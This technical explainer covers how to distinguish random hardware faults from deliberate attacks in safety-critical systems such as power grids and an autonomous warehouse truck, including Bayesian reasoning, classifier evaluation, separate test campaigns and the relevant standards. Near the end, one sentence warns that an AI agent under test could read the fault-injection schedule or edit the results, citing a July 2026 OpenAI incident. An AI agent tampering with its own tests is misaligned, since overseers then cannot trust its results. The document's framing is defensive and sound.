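Authentication is more informative when combined with a checksum. A 32-bit CRC catches almost all noise but no competent forgery, while a forger without the key can't produce the right authentication code. A message with a correct checksum and a wrong code is therefore very unlikely to result from noise on the line, though it could come from a replacement part with the wrong key. Some networks don't provide this signal. *SECREDAS* notes that CAN, a common network inside cars, was designed for safety problems but not security ones.

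Attackers can imitate the timing of natural errors, but this slows them down. With a 0.34% chance of success per attempt, an attacker needs 204 attempts for an even chance of succeeding. If each attempt leaves one corrected error and natural errors occur once in 30 days, making 204 attempts at that rate would take almost 17 years. An attacker with access to 204 devices could instead make one attempt on each within a month. An operator would notice this only by comparing errors across all the devices.

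A sensor's readings alone may not show whether it is under attack or has broken down. *CAV-AD* (2024), a method for finding malicious sensors in connected cars, models attacks as a sudden jump, a constant reading, a gradual drift or a fixed offset. But according to *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (2021), anomalous readings can also come from wrong calibration, the sensor's own limits or the environment. If an attacker exactly reproduces the drift of an ageing sensor, no classifier can distinguish the attack from ageing using that sensor's readings alone.

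The test scenarios in *Online Dictionary Learning Based Fault and Cyber Attack Detection for Power Systems* (Intriago and Zhang, 2021) include both line maintenance and forged remote commands to disconnect equipment. Either can take a power line out of service, so other records, such as who sent the command and whether anyone had planned the work, may help tell them apart.

### Six memory errors in one hour

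The numbers in this example are invented. A computer's memory normally corrects one error in 30 days, or 720 hours. One day it corrects six in a single hour. If errors arrived independently at the normal rate, the probability of at least six in a given hour would be approximately

(1/720)⁶ / 6! ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Even if a million such computers ran for ten years, the chance of seeing one such hour would be about one in a billion, so independent random errors are not a credible explanation.

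That doesn't make an attack likely, because a failing memory chip can also produce a burst of errors. Suppose failing chips are 1,000 times as common as attacks on this kind of computer, and that 30% of failing chips and 60% of attacks produce a burst like this one. The odds in favour of a failing chip are then

1,000 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 500 to 1

The burst is twice as likely under an attack as under a chip failure, so it halves the odds of a chip failure rather than an attack. The 10⁻²⁰ figure doesn't affect these odds, because it concerns a third explanation that the burst has already ruled out.

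Stronger evidence could change the conclusion. Suppose the log also shows a program repeatedly accessing the neighbouring memory rows just before the errors, and that this happens in 50% of attacks but only 0.1% of chip failures. The odds of a chip failure to an attack become 500 × 0.001 / 0.5 = 1, so the two are equally likely. Multiplying this way is valid only if the signals are independent once the cause is known, so two sensors that react to the same voltage dip should not count as two pieces of evidence.

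The numbers are also less stable for attacks than for chip failures. The prior odds may shift within days if someone publishes a working attack, and attackers, unlike failing chips, can deliberately lower the 60% by spacing out the errors.

If a breakdown is 500 times as likely as an attack, a response meant only for attacks is worthwhile when missing an attack would do more than 500 times as much harm as responding needlessly. Shutting down a hospital server may not meet this condition, but copying its log to another computer probably does. Moving important data out of the suspect chip is sensible whatever the cause. A mechanism can often start with such steps and diagnose the cause when more evidence is available.

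### How well do trained classifiers do?

*The Wisdom of the Crowd* (Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 classifiers on a simulated power grid with 11 kinds of electrical fault and six attacks. The attacks falsified either the scaling of current or voltage measurements or the GPS time signal. The two best classifiers labelled 99.88% of test samples correctly.

This result is weak evidence about new events. Each fault and attack occurred only once, for half a second, in the 22 seconds of training data. The researchers set aside 20% of the individual samples for testing, so a test sample was often less than a millisecond from a training sample of the same event.

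Another test used a separate six-second recording with three faults and two attacks. The best classifiers identified all five events, but others often produced no classification. One of the two best classifiers in the first test classified only 48.7% of the recording, compared with 98.8% for the other. The attacks followed a fixed script, and two are too few to estimate an error rate. A classifier that identifies both could still miss up to 78% of such attacks, at 95% confidence.

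Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases in *HydroJEV*, using simulated water networks. Their classifiers had to label each six-hour record as an attack, a physical fault, a faulty sensor or normal operation. An attack calls for incident response, a burst pipe for a repair crew and a faulty sensor for a maintenance ticket. A conventional classifier trained on 200 labelled records scored 0.91 on familiar kinds of event, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25.

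When Mu and colleagues removed one kind of event from the training data and tested the classifier on it, the score fell to between 0.23 and 0.26. The drop is partly due to the experiment's design, because burst pipes were the only physical fault in the training data and removing them left the classifier with no examples of physical faults. With the full training data, the classifier averaged 0.69 on new families of events, which is probably a better guide to how it would handle something unfamiliar.

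One new family consisted of look-alike attacks, such as a secret pump swap that resembles an operator's routine rotation. The table shows how many of 50 attacks each method classed as an attack or a physical fault, rather than as something harmless.

| Method | Familiar attacks | Look-alike attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier trained on labelled records | 48 | 29 |
| Rules written by hand | 33 | 22 |
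| Jev, a fast general-purpose model without special training | 37 | 20 |
| Language model glm-5.2 | 39 | 20 |
| Language model deepseek-v4-pro | 38 | 30 |

The researchers fixed these disguises in advance. An attacker who adjusted them to the classifier's verdicts would probably do better.

Even a good classifier can be wrong most of the time when it reports an attack. In a smaller test with 64 attack records and 43 harmless alarms, the rules and Jev together caught 81.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the harmless alarms. If harmless alarms are 1,000 times as common as attacks, the odds are still about 86 to 1 that an alarm flagged as an attack is harmless.

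Ahsan and colleagues add software logs to the physical measurements. For systems that manage solar panels, batteries and similar equipment, their method traces how a measured value passes through the program and influences a command. It then compares the recorded events with patterns typical of faults and attacks. The method reached the wrong conclusion in one of five case studies, which are too few to establish an error rate. It also starts from an incident report, which is too late to guide the first response. An attacker who controls the management software may also be able to alter its logs.

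### A monitor that detects bit flips but not their cause

A monitor can also be built into the chip that runs a neural network. In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) propose counters that collect statistics on each layer's results, such as the share of values close to zero. A classifier compares these with a profile of the undamaged network and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

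The monitor detected 91.3% of single random bit flips and 97.4% of cases with eight flips. Rahaman and colleagues also tested attacks that chose bits and inputs to keep the statistics looking normal. Detection accuracy was at least 93.8%, and the monitor missed at most 5.8% of these attacks. This is better evidence than results from a fixed collection of attacks, but the monitor's developers ran the attacks. The figures also come from a software emulation with a larger classifier than the one designed for the chip.

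False alarms could be a problem in continuous use. In the test with single flips, the false-alarm rate was 4.2%. If that rate applied to every check, a device that checked once a second would raise about 150 false alarms an hour.

The monitor doesn't identify the cause of a bit flip. Its training data has only two labels, clean and compromised, and random flips count as compromised. Random and malicious flips also get the same repair, which resets unusual weights to the layer's average. On ResNet-18, this raised accuracy from 0.1% after an attack to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%. That may be enough after a particle strike, but an attacker can flip the bits again.

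The monitor's log would also overrepresent damaging flips, which could make random faults look like a targeted attack. In 32-bit weights, the monitor detected 95% to 98% of flips in the exponent, which can change a weight enormously, but only 70% to 75% of flips in the bits that hold the finer digits.

### Testing the classifier itself

A fair test injects both causes with matched symptoms. For the memory example, a tester could produce six corrected errors in an hour with a worn chip, then produce the same pattern with deliberate memory accesses on the same computer under the same load. Without this matching, a classifier may rely on an accidental difference, such as the computer always being busier during the attacks. If the two cases agree in every signal the classifier receives, it can't do better than the prior odds and should return "unknown". The tester should therefore report how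 often the classifier returns "unknown".

Testers need to report both the share of breakdowns classed as attacks and the share of attacks classed as breakdowns. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because if breakdowns are 1,000 times as common as attacks, a classifier that labels every event a breakdown is right 99.9% of the time. Reporting only one of the two shares is not enough either, because improving one can make the other worse. When Mu and colleagues added rules based on the physics of pumps, the system recognised 97% of one kind of hidden pump attack, up from 34%. But it then classed every case of pump wear as an attack, although it had correctly recognised 65% of them before.

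A random campaign can estimate how often the classifier mistakes a breakdown for an attack, but estimating how often it mistakes an attack for a breakdown needs a different kind of test. If breakdowns are 1,000 times as common as attacks and the classifier recognises 90% of attacks, an attack verdict is more likely right than wrong only if the classifier mistakes fewer than 0.09% of breakdowns for attacks. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low takes about 3,300 breakdowns with none mistaken for an attack.

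The share of missed attacks depends on what the attacker tries, so measuring it requires an attack campaign. The testers should know how the classifier works and try to make their attacks look like wear, for example by starting with rare errors and slowly increasing their number. They can also attack the classifier directly. *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids* (2023) describes inputs crafted to make a power-grid fault classifier choose a wrong class. A low miss rate applies only to the attacks tried, so the testers should also report how much effort the easiest missed attack took.

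Testers should also make a harmless disturbance look like an attack. If the system then locks itself, an attacker can shut it down without breaking in.

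## How should one test programme combine both kinds of test?

Random and attack campaigns can share a machine, a test track and most of their software, but each needs its own claim, selection rule and results. One example is a driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse. An AI model steers it from camera images. A perception monitor compares the obstacles the model reports with those a laser scanner detects, and triggers a stop if they disagree. A watchdog triggers a stop if the control program's heartbeat, a signal that it is still running, fails to arrive. The stop function has two channels, and either can cut the motor's power on its own. All numbers for the truck are invented.

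### A plan in eight steps

The tester fills in the plan from top to bottom before the first run.

| Step | Random campaign | Attack campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | After a memory flip, the truck still stops in time for a person in at least 99.9% of cases | An outsider on the warehouse network can't keep the truck from stopping in time for a person |
| 2. Cause | Particle strikes and worn memory cells | Someone who wants to cause a collision |
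| 3. Model | One flipped bit, anywhere in memory, at any moment of a drive | Knows the design, can send network messages, can't touch the truck, has four weeks |
| 4. Selection | Uniform random sample | Search that uses the result of each attempt |
| 5. Workload and outcome | Twelve routes with a dummy in the way; failure means stopping too late | The same |
| 6. References | Drives without faults | Drives without attacks, and attacks with the mechanism switched off |
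| 7. Stopping rule | After 3,000 runs | After four weeks |
| 8. Report | Runs, failures and upper limit | Attacks found, effort and success rate of each |

The claim that "the truck is resilient to faults" is untestable because it doesn't specify which faults it covers or how many failures are acceptable. Programming mistakes need their own claim and tests because neither claim in the table covers them.

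Tecnalia's *Sabotage* (2018), an article about a simulation tool for fault injection, lists the questions that define a campaign: where to inject faults, which fault model to use, what triggers the faults and where to observe their effects. In an attack campaign, the testers playing the attacker decide where, how and when to attack, so the plan instead specifies what they know, what they can access and how long they have.

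The safety and attack campaigns can use the same simulator with different fault models. C V and colleagues represent safety faults as a bit that flips once or stays stuck at 0 or 1, and electromagnetic or laser attacks as several flips.

The attacker model also has to list the attackers it leaves out. *Safety of machinery* (2023), an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) specification on the security of machines' safety controls, does not cover physical manipulation such as a bypass. The truck's plan has the same gap, which matters because warehouse workers can touch the truck all day. The plan also shouldn't leave out network attacks just because nobody seems to have a reason to attack a pallet truck. PERA's *Combined Cybersecurity and SIS/SIL Design*, a training module for the process industry, points out that a careless attack on one target can hit another system.

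Testing every fault can be better than sampling in the random campaign when there are few enough possible faults. If the truck sends 40 kinds of message during a stop and each could get lost at any of 50 moments, 2,000 runs cover every case in which one message is lost. That result would count towards the claims about both random failure and attack, though only for single lost messages. Faults that an engineer picks because they look interesting can reveal defects, but they belong in a separate list, since they are neither a random sample nor an adaptive search.

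The tester needs to define "too late" using what Tecnalia calls the fault tolerant time interval, the time a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs. Suppose the truck drives at 2 metres per second, the dummy appears 3 metres ahead and braking takes 1 metre. The truck can travel 2 metres before it has to brake, which leaves one second to detect the fault and react. If the monitor raises the alarm only after 1.2 seconds, the run still counts as a failure. The software that C V and colleagues present records late detections as a separate class for this reason.

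A truck with an AI model needs many fault-free reference runs, because camera noise and timing differ from one drive to the next. If the truck stops too late in 2 of 2,000 drives without faults, the tester should expect about 3 late stops in 3,000 drives with injected faults, even if the faults do nothing. The tester also has to check that each fault took effect, since a run in which the injector failed would otherwise count as a pass.

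### Why the stopping rule comes before the start

If none of 3,000 random runs fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of such faults are dangerous, but only if the tester chose the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true share is 0.15% and the tester restarts the count after every failure, without repairing anything, until 3,000 runs in a row have passed. That takes about 60,000 runs on average, which a simulator may finish in a few days. The tester would then report a limit of 0.1%, which the truck exceeds.

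The plan can allow for failures. About 4,750 runs with one failure support the same 0.1% limit, but again the tester has to choose the number of runs beforehand. If the developer repairs the cause of a failure, the tester has to start a new campaign from zero, because the earlier runs tested the truck as it was before the repair.

The plan limits the attack campaign by effort instead of by number of runs. Testers who succeed on the second day should still use the remaining time, because an easier attack may exist and the developer will need to know about both. Once they have an attack, they keep its settings constant and repeat it, perhaps 100 times, to measure how often it works. That success rate should exclude failed attempts from the search.

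### The same problem with two causes

The two campaigns are easiest to compare when a random fault and a deliberate one cause the same problem for the truck. Each row of the table pairs two such faults.

| Problem and its two causes | If the truck passes with the random cause, one can say | If it passes with the deliberate cause, one can say | Neither pass permits one to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control program stops: its heartbeat gets lost, or an attacker forges it | The watchdog is on and stops the truck when the program dies | The watchdog rejected the testers' forgeries, made without the secret key | It would detect an attacker who has taken over the program and its key |
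| Distances are off by about 10 cm: the sensor is noisy, or an attacker feeds it a chosen signal | The truck copes with noise of this size and kind | The monitor caught the signals designed to mislead it | It would catch an attacker who deceives the camera and the scanner consistently |
| One bit in memory flips: at random, or where an attacker selects | At most a stated share of random flips is dangerous | A search with stated effort found no dangerous flip | No dangerous flip exists, or the truck withstands several at once |
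| The monitor answers 0.3 seconds late: under normal load, or overloaded as a person steps out | Ordinary delays leave enough time to stop | The truck stops in time under this much hostile traffic at the worst moment | It would cope with more traffic, or with inputs that take longer to process |
| Fifty log entries are missing: a disk fault damaged them, or an intruder removed them | Investigators can see that entries are missing | They can see this even if an intruder with the stated access tries to hide it | They can recover the entries, or trust a log whose recording program the intruder controlled |

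If the truck passes with the random cause and fails with the deliberate one, the tester can attribute the failure to deliberate selection, because the routes, the dummy and the size of the disturbance were the same. If it fails with both, the developer should repair the weakness that the random cause exposed before starting an attack search.

Random and deliberate errors of the same size can have different effects. Suppose the monitor averages 25 distance readings to smooth out noise. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm shrink to about 2 cm in the average because they partly cancel. An attacker who adds 10 cm to every reading shifts the average by the full 10 cm, since these errors all have the same sign, although no single reading looks worse than before.

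Log protection can have a similar gap. Many logs store a checksum of the previous entry with each new one, so a damaged entry breaks the chain. An intruder who can write to the log can delete entries and recalculate the checksums that follow, or cut off the end, which doesn't break the chain. Immediately sending a copy of every entry to another computer would reveal both changes, unless the intruder controls that computer too.

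Suppliers may have tested only one half of a row. The OPC Foundation's specification for safety communication covers only functional safety, and its compliance tests leave out security on the assumption that the underlying methods provide enough of it. The specification also calls for a separate threat and risk analysis of the finished application. A truck maker that buys a communication module that passed these tests may have good evidence of how it handles lost heartbeats, but still has to test it with forged ones.

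### A 99.6% pass rate that hides a 40% failure rate

Suppose the tester completes 9,900 random runs without a failure and 100 attack runs, 40 of which end in a successful attack. The combined result is 9,960 passes in 10,000 runs, or 99.6%. A manager who sees only this figure will probably approve the truck. But an attacker who can make five independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

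The pooled figure depends mostly on how many random runs the tester does. With the same truck and the same attacks, it would be 96% after 900 random runs and 99.96% after 99,900. Pooling also misrepresents the random result. The 9,900 clean random runs alone put an upper limit of about 0.03% on the share of random faults that are dangerous, but the pooled failure rate is 0.4%, thirteen times as high.

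Pooling can even rank two versions of the truck in the wrong order.

| | Random runs | Failures | Attack runs | Successful attacks | Pooled pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 9,900 | 0 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 99.6% |
| Version B | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 99.0% |

If the testers used the same attacks on both versions, version B resists them four times as well as the other version and had no more random failures than it did. Its pooled score is lower only because its testers attacked it more often. A developer who has to report a pooled score therefore has a reason to cut back on attack tests.

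The tester can't avoid this problem with a weighted average, because nobody knows what share of a new truck's faults in real use will come from attackers. That share would also change over time, because word of an attack that works 40% of the time will attract more attackers.

The report needs to explain even the 40%. If the 100 runs repeated one fixed attack, its success rate is probably between 30% and 50%. If each run tried a different attack, the 40% mainly reflects how good the testers' ideas were, and a list of the 40 successful attacks would be more useful.

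### What each campaign can learn from the other

Suppose a random bit flip changes the truck's braking delay, and the truck stops too late. This counts as one failure in the random campaign, but it also gives the attack testers something to investigate, because an attacker might be able to change the same delay through a software update or a maintenance command sent over the network. Runs in which the truck stopped with only a few hundredths of a second to spare are also worth passing on to them, since an attacker may be able to use up that time.

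Each successful attack becomes a regression test, which the developer repeats after every change to check that the weakness has not come back. A pass shows only that the old attack no longer works, so after a repair the attack testers should try variations of it, as a real attacker would.

The developer has to count random runs and attack tests separately throughout. If 20 regression tests pass every night for a year, the developer will record 7,300 passes. Adding these to the random runs would make the limit on dangerous faults look much tighter, although the passes cover only the same 20 faults. Adding the original successful attacks to the random failures would distort the estimate the other way, because the testers searched for those faults instead of drawing them at random.

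Testers can still check the two results against each other. If the attack testers find a group of dangerous flips that makes up one in four million of the fault space, 9,900 clean random runs are no surprise. If the group makes up 1%, a random campaign of that size should have hit it about 99 times, so one of the set-ups must be wrong, perhaps because the injector never reached that part of memory.

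An attack can also reveal a kind of naturally occurring fault that the random campaign left out. Flooding the network might show that the monitor stalls when two messages arrive out of order, which a bad cable could also cause. The tester should then add reordered messages to the fault model and run a new random campaign. The old result remains valid for the faults it covered.

### Attacks during a breakdown

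An attack that fails against a truck with no defects may succeed against one with a defect. Suppose each of the stop function's two channels is broken 0.1% of the time, because a self-test finds defects only the next morning. If the channels break independently, both are broken one millionth of the time. If an attacker can block one channel, the stop function fails whenever the other is broken, which is a thousand times as often. If the attacker can try this on a fleet of 500 trucks, the chance that at least one of them can't stop is 39%.

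To find such combinations, the tester needs runs with neither disturbance, with the breakdown alone, with the attack alone and with both. If the truck fails only when both are present, the tester would not have found the problem by running either campaign alone. The result belongs in the attack table, with the breakdown listed as a condition. Multiplying the attack's success rate by the breakdown's natural probability would be valid only if the attacker could not detect, wait for or cause the breakdown.

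Nobody can test every attack with every breakdown, so a reasonable start is to list the states in which the truck keeps driving with something broken and repeat the strongest known attacks in each. For example, if the truck drives on at walking pace after the laser scanner fails, the monitor has nothing to compare the camera images with, and a manipulated image that it would normally catch may go undetected.

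High fault rates are worth testing separately, even without an attacker. Semiconductor Engineering warns that frequent faults can corrupt even the voting step in a redundant system. The tester can inject frequent random faults for a period, then repeat this while the attack testers are at work.

The tester should also reverse the order and inject random faults after the truck has successfully defended itself against an attack. If the truck detects an intrusion and cuts itself off from the network, it can no longer receive a warning about a blocked aisle, so a sensor failure in the next few minutes may be more dangerous than usual.

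### When the test equipment is a way in

Testers often add an interface to the truck's software that lets them suppress heartbeats or replace sensor readings on command. If that interface remains in the finished product, an attacker who finds it can do the same. The debugging interfaces that Wiersma and Pareja attacked are also left over from development.

The interface can be removed before delivery, but the delivered program then differs from the tested one. Hoffmann and colleagues found that moving unchanged code to another place in memory could create new exploitable faults. The tester can run most of the campaign with the interface, remove it, and repeat a smaller set of tests on the final version from outside, for instance by unplugging cables and sending network messages. The attack testers should also try the old commands on the final version to confirm that they no longer work.

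The rest of the rig needs protection too. A computer that can disturb every truck in the test hall shouldn't share accounts or networks with trucks in service, and its records of successful attacks should be secured because anyone who stole them could repeat the attacks. Injected faults should also expire automatically, because a truck that loses contact with the rig mid-test might otherwise keep driving with its watchdog suppressed.

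When the system under test is an AI agent with access to files or networks, the test rig also has to be secure against the agent, as the July 2026 incident at OpenAI showed. An agent that can read the injection schedule or edit the results can invalidate a campaign even if there is no outside attacker.

### Separate branches in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a main claim about a system into narrower claims and links each of them to evidence. For the truck, the main claim might be that it stops in time for people in its path, within the stated limits. The results of the different campaigns support different narrower claims.

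| Branch | Narrower claim | Evidence | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Dangerous failures from random faults stay below a stated rate | Random campaign, and failure rates of the parts | New hardware or software, or more failures in use than expected |
| Attacks | Attackers within the attacker model can't prevent a stop | Attack campaign, and proofs for particular faults | A new attack method, a new network connection or a fixed review date |
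| Combinations | Known attacks also fail while the truck drives with a defect | Runs with both disturbances | A change to either of the other branches |

The main claim holds only if every branch holds, so a very good result in one branch can't make up for a bad result in another. If 40% of attacks succeed, the developer has to repair the truck or narrow the claim, for example to warehouses where the truck has no network connection. The narrower claim then depends on somebody checking that nobody connects the truck to a network later.

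The branches also depend on each other. The calculation for random faults assumes that the heartbeat comes from the control program and that the two stop channels fail independently. An intruder can make both assumptions false without changing any failure rate. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, cite the first reported cyber-attack on a safety system to show that a safety argument can become invalid without security measures. In the assurance case, the random branch should therefore list "no one has tampered with the heartbeat" as an assumption and refer to the attack branch for the evidence.

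The branches don't share a common unit of risk. British safety practice asks for risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, but a code of practice on safety and cyber security from the IET, a British engineering institution, lists as a challenge that this is not easily defined for cyber security. Attack results can also go out of date sooner. PERA notes that engineers can validate and freeze a safety design, while security may deteriorate unless someone patches it. If the truck doesn't change for three years, the random-failure result may still be valid, but resilience to attack probably needs a new test campaign.

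### A disputed way to divide the work

The best-known guidance on coordinating functional safety and security in industrial control is the technical report IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC, 2019). It explains how to apply the IEC 61508 series on functional safety together with the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems. It distinguishes a safety domain from a security domain, each with its own activities and responsible people. It also defines a "security environment" as an area of consideration "where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective".

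Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, a mailing-list post written shortly before the technical report of that name was published, explains that under the security environment concept, security specialists analyse the threats and choose countermeasures. Safety engineers then do their own risk analysis on the assumption that security is assured. Ladkin called this assumption rash when nobody has to check whether the security analysis is complete. He preferred a definition from ETSI, a European standards body, which ties the security environment to an explicit list of threats and possible attackers, so a safety engineer can see which threats nobody has considered.

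Ladkin repeated the criticism after publication. In the abstract of *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (2020), Ladkin called the notion of a security environment overly strong and the accompanying risk analysis incomplete. Thomas presented *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (2020) at the same conference and described the report as a misleading guide to the cybersecurity that safety-critical systems need.

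Few safety engineers could carry out a security analysis themselves, so some division of labour is hard to avoid. But calling the countermeasures "effective", as the definition does, is a claim that an attack campaign can test. If a forged heartbeat reached the truck's watchdog, the countermeasures would have failed, and the safety engineers would have to redo any analysis that relied on them.

Ladkin (2019), in a second post titled *IEC TR 63069*, also agreed with a correspondent that the report had ignored harmful interactions between security countermeasures and safety. A brake controller that locks itself permanently after an alarm would be an example. But the published report contains a section on trade-offs, and the draft of its successor addresses the problem more directly. According to PERA's training module, which is based on that draft, a conflict exists when a system misses its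 required performance because safety and security measures are not coordinated. Improving security must not weaken the safety requirements.

The draft also puts the work in a different order from the one Ladkin criticised. Engineers first identify the hazards and allocate safety functions, then use the worst possible consequences as an input to the security assessment. They later consolidate the two sets of requirements and start again if too much risk remains. This order suits a combined test programme because a single hazard analysis can give both campaigns the same definition of failure. PERA describes the draft's contents as purely informative and subject to revision.

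The 2019 report is still the current edition. The catalogue entry by IEC (2019) gives 2026 as its "stability date", when the committee decides whether to confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. A review of the European adoption, CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), ended in February 2026 with a decision to confirm it. The report's successor is to merge it with IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), which IEC withdrew in January 2025. One of the underlying standards, part 2 of IEC 61508, is also being revised, and voting on the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* is scheduled to close on 13 November 2026.

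### Guidance for safety functions that involve AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. The truck's watchdog and stop function are conventional safety functions. If the perception monitor used a neural network, it would be AI inside a safety function, and the tester would also have to inject faults into the network's weights.

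The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is to succeed this report. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for part 1, describes a document that sets requirements for use together with the applicable functional safety standards. The project notice from BSI, the British standards body, includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system" in the scope. General considerations don't oblige a developer to run an attack campaign, so the developer will probably still have to take the attacker model from a security standard. The series was still in preparation in 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April.

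For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, addresses dangerous behaviour that results from insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components, but it does not include attacks among these causes. *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, an article on the trade site Automotive IQ, reports that the document stresses integrating cybersecurity measures. The two descriptions are compatible because a document can recommend protection against attackers without explaining how to show that it works.

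ISO marked this document for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, it registered projects for a full international standard in several parts, including ISO 8800-1 on vocabulary and *Road Vehicles*, part 2, on general requirements. Their proposed scope covers the risk of undesired behaviour "due to AI errors" and again does not mention attacks. Unless that changes during drafting, a car maker that follows the new standard will still need ISO/SAE 21434, or something like it, for the attack branch of the assurance case.
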